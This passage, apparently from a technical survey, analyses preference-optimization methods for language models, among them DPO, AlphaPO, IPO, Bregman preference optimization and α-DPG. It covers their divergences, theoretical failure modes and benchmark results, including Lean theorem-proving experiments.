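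The paper's account of displacement is not entirely consistent either. In its sweep of $\alpha$ from −2 to 2, displacement was largest near $\alpha=0$ and smaller at both extremes. But when explaining the benchmark results, the paper says that negative values displace more than positive ones. The gradient analysis shows that $\alpha$ matters but does not predict which value will work best.

### Results on benchmarks

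Gupta and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the model wrote five responses. A reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) ranked them, and the best and worst formed the training pair. The preferences are thus a model's and not people's. The second benchmark, Arena-Hard, contains 500 difficult technical prompts. Scores are win rates in percent:

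| Model and ranker | Best $\alpha$ | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, PairRM | 0.25 | 22.0 | 29.7 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3, PairRM | 0.25 | 39.2 | 42.1 | 45.4 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3, ArmoRM | 0.25 | 47.2 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 35.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2, ArmoRM | 0.1 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 59.0 | 57.7 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled. On the PairRM data, AlphaPO beats SimPO by a little over three points for both models, without much change in response length. The results for Gemma 2 are mixed, since the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 67.4% to 65.9%, and DPO had the best Arena-Hard score of the three methods at 60.7%. Win rates peaked at a slightly positive $\alpha$ for all three models and fell faster on the negative side.

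The gains may partly reflect tuning and noise. SimPO is AlphaPO at $\alpha=0$, so a search over $\alpha$ is unlikely to lower the best score on the benchmark used to guide it, and the table reports each method's best run. The searches also changed the learning rate for two of the four setups and nearly doubled the margin for Llama 3 with PairRM. On Arena-Hard, the differences from SimPO range from −1.3 to +1.8 points, and each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±2 points.

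The SimPO baseline is also lower than the one Meng and colleagues published. They reported 32.1% and 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 for what appear to be the same Mistral and Llama 3 setups with PairRM. Against those figures, AlphaPO's lead shrinks to less than a point. The published runs may have benefited from some detail that the rerun lacked, in which case AlphaPO would have benefited from it too. An independent comparison would settle this, but these are hard to find. Im and colleagues cite AlphaPO as one remedy for displacement but leave it out of their baselines. In their tests, SimPO, which AlphaPO builds on, beat DPO on Mistral and Llama 3.1 (26.7% against 21.7% on the latter) but lost to it on OLMo 7B, 5.2% to 9.0%.

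None of these scores measure coverage. Both benchmarks use one answer per prompt, so a model that always gives the same good answer can score as well as one that spreads its probability over twenty good ones. For Arena-Hard, Gupta and colleagues had the model pick its most likely token at every step, which hides the rest of the distribution. They report that AlphaPO's KL from the starting model is similar to SimPO's, but a narrower and a broader distribution can have the same KL. Unlike the f-DPO experiments, theirs don't measure entropy or how much repeated samples differ.

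## What the pairwise loss itself minimizes

DPO, f-DPO and AlphaPO compute a response's reward differently, but all three apply the same logistic loss to the difference between two responses' rewards. Minimizing that loss minimizes a separate divergence, which compares the probabilities of choosing each of the two responses rather than distributions over all responses.

### A KL for each pair

Take one pair of responses. Let $P$ be the share of people who prefer $y_1$, and let $q=\sigma(d)$ be the share the model predicts, where $d$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards. A random labeler picks $y_1$ with probability $P$, so the average loss on the pair is

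$$-P\log q-(1-P)\log(1-q)=H(P)+\mathrm{kl}(P\Vert q),$$

$$H(P)=-P\log P-(1-P)\log(1-P),\qquad \mathrm{kl}(P\Vert q)=P\log\frac{P}{q}+(1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the human choice, which training cannot change. The rest is the KL divergence from the human win probability to the model's. The expected loss over a dataset is therefore a constant plus the average of these KLs, weighted by how often each pair appears.

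If people split 70:30 between two responses, the lowest possible average loss is the entropy of that split, 0.611. A DPO policy that is still identical to the reference predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.693. A model that predicts 90% for the preferred response has a loss of 0.765, so a model that is overconfident in the right answer can have a higher loss than one that predicts 50%.

The human probability comes first in this KL, as the target does in forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{other}\Vert\pi)$. But this KL covers only two outcomes, and a low value means only that the model predicts choices well.

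Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this identity to bound how often the model ranks the preferred response higher by implicit reward. If the average KL is $\varepsilon$, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible, so a KL of 0.005 guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best. High accuracy does not ensure that the model writes the better response more often than the worse one. If the reference makes the worse response ten times as likely as the better one and DPO reduces this to five times, the policy ranks the pair correctly but still produces the worse response more often.

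### Same win probabilities, different policies

If the data are unlimited, the model can represent any policy, and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the KL can reach zero on every pair, which requires $d=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. Any increasing link function can produce these differences if its range is wide enough. The range of AlphaPO's link function is sometimes too narrow when $\alpha$ is negative, and AlphaPO's margin moves the optimum away from the true log-odds.

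The comparisons must also connect all the responses. If people compare A with B and B with C, the reward gap between A and C follows by addition. If nobody compares any response in one group with any in another, training can raise every reward in one group by the same amount without changing the loss.

Under these conditions, every link leads to the same win probabilities. The policies still differ, because each link translates the same reward differences into different response probabilities. For the three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the target policies at $\beta=1$ for $\alpha=1$, 0.5, 0 and −1 give the best response probabilities ranging from 46% to 57%. With its own link, though, each policy implies that the best response beats the middle one 73% of the time and the worst one 88% of the time. If the three pairs are equally common,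 all four policies have a loss of 0.510, the lowest possible.

The model's predicted preferences therefore depend on the link as well as the policy. Applying DPO's log link to the $\alpha=1$ policy gives a 79% probability that the best response beats the middle one and a 63% probability that the middle one beats the worst, when both should be 73%.

### Preferences that no rewards can fit

Bradley–Terry may also be false, in which case the log-odds may not add up across three responses, as with AlphaPO's inflated gaps. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 70:30. The ordering is consistent, but Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.69, and they are 0.85. The best-fitting rewards predict 64%, 64% and 76%, so however large the model is, the loss stays above the value it would reach by predicting 70% for each pair.

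Wills and colleagues measure this misfit by adding the log-odds around a triangle,

$$c=\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A),$$

where $\ell(A,B)$ is the log-odds that A beats B. They call $c$ the curl. It is zero for every triangle exactly when Bradley–Terry holds. If a method draws its responses independently from a fixed distribution, the lowest average KL that any set of rewards can reach is at most $\mathbb{E}[c^2]/24$.

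For the 70:30 example with three equally common responses, this bound is 0.0066 and the true minimum is 0.0056. If C instead beats A 70:30, so that the preferences form a cycle, the bound rises to 0.060 and the minimum to 0.055. The best rewards are then all equal, so the model predicts 50:50 for every pair.

A more flexible model can't remove this error. Wills and colleagues prove that the part of their bound due to limited capacity shrinks toward zero as a neural network grows, while the part due to curl remains. Changing the link doesn't help either, because every link models choices through reward differences, which leads to the same compromise.

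Limited capacity is a separate problem. Wills and colleagues cite work by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee showing that a restricted set of policies may be unable to express the true reward even when Bradley–Terry holds. The link then does affect the fit, because it determines which rewards the available policies can express.

### How DPO relates to forward KL

DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes the reverse KL to the reference. Directly maximizing that objective minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO itself corresponds to the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)$, and uses this result to motivate a new training method, EXO, which minimizes the reverse KL.

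Their theorem concerns a version of DPO with $K$ responses per prompt. Draw the responses from the reference policy and score them with a reward model. The rewards define one distribution over the $K$ responses, proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The policy defines another, proportional to $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is the cross-entropy between them:

$$\mathcal L_K=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}\,\log\frac{u(y_i)}{\sum_j u(y_j)}\right].$$

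As $K$ grows, the sums settle down. The ratio $u$ averages to 1 under the reference, so $\sum_j u(y_j)$ approaches $K$, and $\sum_j e^{r(y_j)/\beta}$ approaches $KZ$. Apart from a constant $\log K$, the loss approaches

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}\log u(y)=-\sum_y\pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

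The last term does not depend on the policy, so in the limit training minimizes forward KL to the target.

Ordinary DPO is the case $K=2$, with human choices in place of the reward model's scores. It also places $\beta$ differently, because the human choice depends on $e^{r}$ and the prediction on $u^{\beta}$. If $K$ grows with $\beta$ placed this way, the limit is a forward KL between two distributions, one proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{r}$ and the other to $\pi^{\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta}$. This KL is still zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, but it differs from $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)$ when $\beta\ne1$.

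The pairwise loss can also be far from the forward KL that the $K$-response loss approaches as $K$ grows. Suppose the reference gives response A a probability of 0.1% and response B the rest, and people prefer A 999 times in 1,000. At $\beta=1$, the target gives each response 50%, and an untrained policy has a forward KL of 2.76 to this target. But only 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference contain both responses, so the average KL between win probabilities is 0.0014. The $K$-response loss gets close to its limit only when $K$ is well above 1,000, because smaller samples often miss A.

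Several descriptions of DPO are therefore correct at once:

| What is measured | Divergence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the original objective | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Reverse |
| Distance from the target when reinforcement learning maximizes that objective | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$ | Reverse |
| DPO's loss on each pair | $\mathrm{kl}(P\Vert q)$ | Human choice first |
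| Ji and colleagues' version as $K\to\infty$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)$ | Forward |

Ji and colleagues use "forward" and "reverse" as in the table, though some papers swap the names.

#### What follows for limited models

The direction of KL affects the optimum only if the policy cannot equal $\pi^*$, and Ji and colleagues argue that a language model usually can't. They cite a proof that models that generate text one token at a time cannot represent every distribution defined by a score for the whole response. In that case, forward KL gives a mass-covering fit and reverse KL a mode-seeking one, as with the single Gaussian. They prefer reverse KL because users see samples from the policy, and those samples should be good.

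The EXO paper offers two pieces of evidence that DPO spreads probability too widely. The first compares the reward reached at each KL from the reference in a film-review task with a known reward. Multi-response DPO did better with four responses than pairwise DPO did, but worse with eight than with four, which the paper attributes to forward KL. The second estimates the policies' probabilities on 256 reference samples for one randomly chosen prompt. Pairwise DPO gave too much probability to responses the reference rarely produces, while EXO matched the target more closely where the reference probability was high.

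This is suggestive, but one prompt is weak evidence. The pairwise policy is also the case furthest from the theorem's limit, and its excess probability on rare responses may instead arise because the training pairs hardly constrain those responses.

### Responses missing from the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues study that explanation in *The Importance of Online Data*. Their counterexample has three possible responses. The training pairs come from the reference policy, which never produces the third response.

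Suppose the reference gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 50% each and $y_3$ 0%, and people are indifferent between $y_1$ and $y_2$. A policy that gives the three responses 45%, 45% and 10% predicts the 50:50 choice exactly, so its DPO loss is as low as possible. But $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is infinite because the policy gives $y_3$ positive probability and the reference gives it none, so the policy scores minus infinity under the original objective.

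DPO's loss ignores shifts in reward, so Song and colleagues also assume that the implicit rewards on the covered responses are almost right in absolute terms. Even a stricter loss that enforced this would not be enough to catch the error. In the example at $\beta=0.1$, if each covered response loses a tenth of its probability, its implicit reward changes by only $0.1\log 0.9\approx-0.01$. A policy that gives 98% to $y_3$ changes these rewards by −0.39.

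A real language model gives every string some probability, so the KL is finite but can be large. If $y_3$ had a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, the 45/45/10 policy would have a KL of about 6.6 from the reference, and nothing in the training data would reveal it.

Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. Any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective has a KL from the reference of at most the range of the rewards divided by $\beta$. Song and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning needs the reference to cover only policies within a limited KL of it. DPO's guarantee requires that no policy make any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does. Since a policy could give the same response every time, every response must have a reference probability of at least $1/C$. With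 $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, $C$ would have to be at least $10^{500}$.

DPO works as well as it does because neural networks generalize from the responses they train on to similar ones. The counterexample assumes no such generalization. Song and colleagues propose a remedy, HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty computed on fresh samples. On Reddit summarization, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy.

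### Unanimous preferences and IPO

DPO also has trouble with responses in the data when one is always preferred to the other. When $P=1$, the log-odds are infinite, so no finite reward gap is large enough. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the target then gives the losing response zero probability for any $\beta$. The KL penalty remains in the objective but has no effect on that pair.

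Small samples can make real disagreement look like unanimity. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time. With one judgement per pair, which is common in preference datasets, every pair looks unanimous. A flexible enough model trained indefinitely would push the reward gap in every pair toward infinity.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because its separate reward model tends to underfit, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this accidental protection, though stopping training early can provide some of it.

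Their own solution starts from a more general objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison and $\Psi$ is an increasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, which gives the target of RLHF and DPO. With this choice, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

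Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets $\Psi(P)=P$ instead. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1. The target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\beta}$, so it changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

For two responses that $\mu$ produces equally often, the difference in average win rate is $P-\tfrac12$. At $\beta=0.1$, the two methods multiply the reference's odds by:

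| Share who prefer the better response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4,800 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 1 million | 20 |
| 99% | $9\times10^{19}$ | 134 |
| 100% | infinity | 148 |

IPO needs no reward model either. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it, the loss for a pair is

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac12\right)^2.$$

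The logistic loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, but this one rises again once the difference in implicit reward passes ½. If the winner varies from labeler to labeler, the best difference for a single pair is

$$P\cdot\tfrac12-(1-P)\cdot\tfrac12=P-\tfrac12,$$

the same value as in the two-response target. IPO therefore keeps DPO's log link and its reverse-KL regularizer. It changes the reward that people's choices stand for, and it replaces the KL between win probabilities with a squared error.

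The bounded reward has drawbacks. IPO barely distinguishes a 99% preference from a unanimous one, even when there is enough data to tell them apart. With three or more responses, its target also depends on which ones $\mu$ supplies for comparison, whereas DPO's target does not if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem either, since Song and colleagues prove that it can end up infinitely far from the reference.

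Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting in small artificial problems. On benchmarks, the two methods perform similarly. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, published win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are 48.2% for DPO and 46.8% for IPO, while those on Arena-Hard are 35.2% for DPO and 36.6% for IPO.

### Bregman preference optimization

A squared error is not the only alternative to the pairwise KL. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, describe a family of losses that leave DPO's target unchanged. They compare two ratios for each pair:

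$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{P(y_l\succ y_w)}{P(y_w\succ y_l)},\qquad R=\left[\frac{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]^{\beta}=e^{-d}.$$

$R_{\text{data}}$ is people's odds against the observed winner, and $R$ is the model's odds against it. When the two agree on every pair, the policy equals $\pi^*$. Bregman preference optimization (BPO) measures the gap between them with a Bregman divergence, which is the height of a strictly convex function $h$ at $R_{\text{data}}$ above its tangent at $R$. This height is zero only when $R=R_{\text{data}}$, so with a flexible enough model, every choice of $h$ gives the same optimal policy.

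Nobody observes $R_{\text{data}}$, only individual choices. But multiplying $R_{\text{data}}$ by the probability of a choice gives the probability of the opposite choice, so an average that contains $R_{\text{data}}$ equals an average over the same pairs with winner and loser exchanged. Exchanging them turns $R$ into $1/R$. Up to a constant, the divergence is therefore the average of

$$h'(R)\,R-h(R)-h'(1/R),$$

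which requires only the policy, the reference and the observed choices. One choice of $h$ turns this into $\log(1+R)$, which is exactly the DPO loss.

Kim and colleagues recommend a power function for $h$, the scaled Basu power divergence (SBA), with an index $\lambda$. It changes how strongly each pair pulls on the policy. The strength of that pull, measured as the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference $d$, is

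$$\text{DPO: }\frac{R}{1+R},\qquad \text{SBA: }\frac{R^{\lambda+1}+R^{-\lambda}}{4}.$$

The 4 makes the two equal at $R=1$, where training starts. At other values of $R$ they differ:

| Loss | Winner predicted at 91% ($R=0.1$) | 50% ($R=1$) | 9% ($R=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| SBA, $\lambda=-0.5$ | 0.16 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| SBA, $\lambda=0$ | 0.28 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| SBA, $\lambda=1$ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 25 |

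At $\lambda=-0.5$ the loss is $e^{-d/2}$. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on pairs about which the model is already confident, whether it is right or wrong, but the optimum stays the same. In every row, if a response predicted to win 91% of the time does win 91% of the time, the many small gradients that raise its predicted probability exactly balance the few large ones that lower it.

That balance requires some labelers to choose the other response, so it doesn't exist for a pair with only one judgement. For $\lambda>0$, the SBA loss on such a pair decreases without bound as the model becomes more confident in the labeler's choice, and the gradient toward more confidence grows. Kim and colleagues found that BPO sometimes produced very large gradients when $R$ became small, and they kept $R$ from going below 0.01 in their dialogue runs, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 99%.

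#### A power in the loss and a power in the link

f-DPO and AlphaPO apply a power to the policy's probabilities, which changes the reward that a policy expresses and therefore the target. SBA applies a power to the odds after the link has done its work. Its target is DPO's, and $\lambda$ can matter only because real training stops early, uses finite data and works with limited models.

Kim and colleagues compared both uses by training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 100 test prompts against the preferred responses in the dataset:

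| Method | Change from DPO | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | link | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | link | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| Chi-squared, following χPO | link | 53.5% | 2.37 |
| BPO with SBA | loss | 57.0% | 3.01 |

The link variants trade quality against variety, as in the original f-DPO experiments, while SBA improved both. But with 100 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about five points, so SBA's 8.5-point lead over DPO could be partly due to chance. Kim and colleagues also tried several values of $\lambda$ on this dataset, which gives SBA an advantage over a DPO baseline with fixed settings.

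Results on larger models are in the same direction. With Mistral 7B, replacing DPO's logistic loss raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%. Adding BPO to SimPO raised it from 21.5% to 23.7% on Mistral and from 53.7% to 55.9% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, although the SimPO runs on Mistral used a mix of the SBA and logistic losses.

Developers can change both the link and the loss, since the two are separate choices. When Kim and colleagues used SBA with f-DPO's forward-KL link, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.5% and entropy fell from 3.35 to 3.24. With the Jensen–Shannon link, the win rate rose from 52% to 55% and entropy rose from 2.72 to 2.86. The forward-KL model still had a much lower win rate and higher entropy than DPO, so the link had a much larger effect than the loss in this experiment.

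## Fitting a chosen target with different divergences

Changing the regularizer changes the target. A developer can instead fix the target $\pi^*$ and choose only the divergence that measures the policy's distance from it. This choice matters because the trained policy doesn't fully reach the target in practice.

### The weight on each sampled response

The distance to reduce is $D_f(\pi,\pi^*)=\sum_y\pi^*(y)\,f\big(\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)\big)$. When we differentiate with respect to the model's weights, the factor $\pi^*$ cancels:

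$$\nabla D_f=\sum_y f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)\nabla\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) proved this formula and built a training method on it, f-DPG. DPG stands for distributional policy gradient, an older method limited to forward KL. f-DPG samples responses from the policy and weights the gradient of each one's log-probability by $-f'(\pi/\pi^*)$. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with $-f'$ as the reward, except that the reward changes whenever the policy does. As before, subtracting a constant from every weight doesn't change the average gradient.

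Let $\rho=\pi^*/\pi$, so that a large $\rho$ means that the policy produces a response too rarely. In the α family the weight is $(\rho^\alpha-1)/\alpha$.

| Fitting divergence | Weight | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.01$ | $\rho=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$ | $\log\rho$ | $-\infty$ | −4.6 | 4.6 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | $2(\sqrt\rho-1)$ | −2 | −1.8 | 18 |
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)$ | $\rho-1$ | −1 | −0.99 | 99 |
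| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{1+\rho}{2}$ | −0.69 | −0.68 | 3.9 |
| Total variation | $\pm\frac12$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Reverse KL puts an unlimited penalty on responses that the target excludes and a modest bonus on those the policy neglects. Forward KL limits the penalty but not the bonus. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a response's target probability to its policy probability. For the standard RLHF target, $\log\rho$ equals the KL-penalized reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant, so ordinary RLHF is the reverse-KL case of f-DPG ($\alpha=0$).

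### The 2023 experiments

Go and colleagues tried reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation on thirteen tasks, mostly with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. Some targets came from a reward with a KL penalty, such as a reward for positive sentiment. Others restricted the original model to texts that satisfy a condition, such as containing the word "amazing". A third kind fixed an average over all texts, for example by requiring half of generated biographies to have more female than male pronouns.

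Go and colleagues found that no divergence was best on every task. On sentiment, reverse KL gave the highest scores and came closest to the target as measured by reverse KL, but it had low entropy and did badly on the other three divergences. On the required-word tasks, forward KL came last even when they measured the result in forward KL. Reverse KL did best on the pronoun task, though apparently with less variety. Total variation did poorly on a task where the original model was already close to the target, because tiny differences switch its weight between −½ and ½. They recommended Jensen–Shannon as the default because it did not do comparably badly on any task.

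The ranking of the divergences stayed much the same in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. In a more informative test, the policy could represent the target exactly, but forward KL still lagged, and reverse KL lost entropy early in training before recovering it. Neither result can be explained by the policy being unable to represent the target, so some of the difference between divergences must come from the path that training takes.

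### Large ratios, unknown normalizers and unseen responses

A simple calculation reproduces the trouble forward KL has with required words. "Wikileaks" appeared in about 8 of every million GPT-2 samples, so a text containing it has $\rho=125{,}000$ at the start of training. The gap in weight between texts with and without the word is 125,000 under forward KL, 11.7 under Jensen–Shannon and 1 under total variation. All three initially push in the same direction because there are only two distinct weights, but a single sample containing the word produces a step about 10,000 times larger under forward KL than under Jensen–Shannon.

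Long responses make large ratios routine. If the target gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the policy does, $\rho$ is about 17,000. The weight is then 17,000 at $\alpha=1$, 261 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 9.8 at $\alpha=0$. Wang (2025), in *APO*, gives the variance of the gradient as roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho^{2\alpha}]-\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho^{\alpha}]\big)^2,$$

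on the assumption that $\nabla\log\pi$ has a similar size for every response. At $\alpha=1$ this is the chi-squared divergence of the target from the policy, which a few large ratios can dominate. Larger batches reduced the variance in Go and colleagues' runs, but forward KL still trailed.

Computing $\rho$ also requires the normalizer $Z$ of the target $\pi^*=P/Z$. We can estimate $Z$ from policy samples because $Z=\mathbb{E}_\pi[P/\pi]$. For the α family, $\rho^\alpha=Z^{-\alpha}(P/\pi)^\alpha$, so an error in $Z$ only rescales the gradient for that prompt. This changes the prompt's weight relative to other prompts, except at $\alpha=0$, where the error has no effect. With Jensen–Shannon or total variation, an error in $Z$ also changes how responses to the same prompt are weighted relative to each other.

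The last drawback means that forward KL covers less in practice than its reputation suggests. Suppose the target gives a response a probability of 10% and the policy gives it one in a million. An importance weight of about 100,000 makes the estimate correct on average, but a run that draws 100,000 responses to that prompt has only about a 10% chance of seeing that response at all. Forward KL can therefore help the policy keep responses it still produces, but it will rarely restore those the policy has almost stopped producing.

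Sampling from the original model instead avoids this. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample answers from the original model and train on only the correct ones. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this also minimizes forward KL. However, it discards many samples on hard problems, and training on a fixed pool of answers can lead to overfitting.

### α-DPG: keeping every verified answer

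Kruszewski and colleagues' explicit target is the original model with its wrong answers filtered out. With $v(y)=1$ for an answer that passes an automatic checker and 0 for one that fails, it is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,v(y)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the share of the original model's answers that pass. The method, α-DPG, fits this target with the α family and gives each sampled answer the weight

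$$\min\big(\rho^{\alpha}-1,\;10\big),$$

and then subtracts the average weight of the other answers to the same problem. (Their 0.25 is 0.75 here.)

Suppose the original model produces two correct proofs equally often, but the policy now produces them 90% and 10% of the time. The weights are:

| $\alpha$ | Overused correct proof | Neglected correct proof | Any wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | 4.0 | −1 |
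| 0.75 | −0.36 | 2.3 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 | 0.17 | −1 |
| 0.001 | −0.0006 | 0.0016 | −1 |

At $\alpha=1$, the difference between the two correct proofs is larger than the difference between correct and incorrect. At $\alpha=0.001$, the difference between the two correct proofs is almost zero, and training becomes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with correctness as the reward.

That end of the scale differs from the reverse KL of earlier sections. A language model gives every string some probability, including wrong answers to which this target gives none, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)$ is infinite for every policy. Kruszewski and colleagues show what takes over near the limit. Let $s$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and $\pi_c$ the policy's distribution among its correct answers. In the numbering used here, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

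$$D_\alpha(\pi,\pi^*)=\frac{1-s^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}+s^{1-\alpha}D_\alpha(\pi_c,\pi^*).$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes producing the correct answers in the wrong proportions. At $\alpha=1$ they become $-\log s$ and an ordinary forward KL, so training can trade one off against the other. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the first term grows like $(1-s)/\alpha$ while the second stays finite, so accuracy dominates.

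Their toy example has three answers, of which the middle one is wrong, and a target of 50%, 0% and 50%. The divergences from that target are:

| Policy | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 34.1 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.8 | 10.6 |

Forward KL ranks the balanced but inaccurate policy first. At $\alpha=0.01$, that policy scores far worse than the other two, which are equally accurate. Those two are nearly tied, even though one of them almost never gives one of the correct answers.

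#### Results on theorem proving

The experiments used Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal proofs. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 solvable problems, with four attempts per problem at each step, and held out 200 problems for testing. The model wrote 256 proofs for each test problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct proof among the 256.

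| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| Training directly on pass@k | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=1$ | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.75$ | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.5$ | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.1$ | 67.0% | 86.0% |
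| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.04$ | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.03$ | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.003$ | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.001$ | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO without a penalty was far more accurate than the original model on a single try, but the original model overtook it at around 16 tries. High values of $\alpha$ improved single-try accuracy by six or seven points without losing coverage. At $\alpha=0.75$, only three problems that the original model could solve became unsolvable. Proofs also stayed more varied at high $\alpha$. The entropy of the lemmas they cited was 3.9 at $\alpha=1$, close to the original model's 4.1, compared with 2.6 for GRPO and 2.5 at $\alpha=0.001$.

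The ranking among the better methods is much less certain. Each test problem counts for half a point of pass@256, so the best score, 88.5%, is four problems above the original model and three above GRPO with a strong penalty. Pass@256 drops by nine problems between $\alpha=0.04$ and 0.03 and then partly recovers, which looks like noise. GRPO with the bonus for unlikely proofs does about as well as α-DPG at $\alpha=0.1$. Without a KL penalty, GRPO's reward is the same for every policy that always answers correctly, however narrow, so the GRPO baseline without the penalty was not fitting the filtered target.

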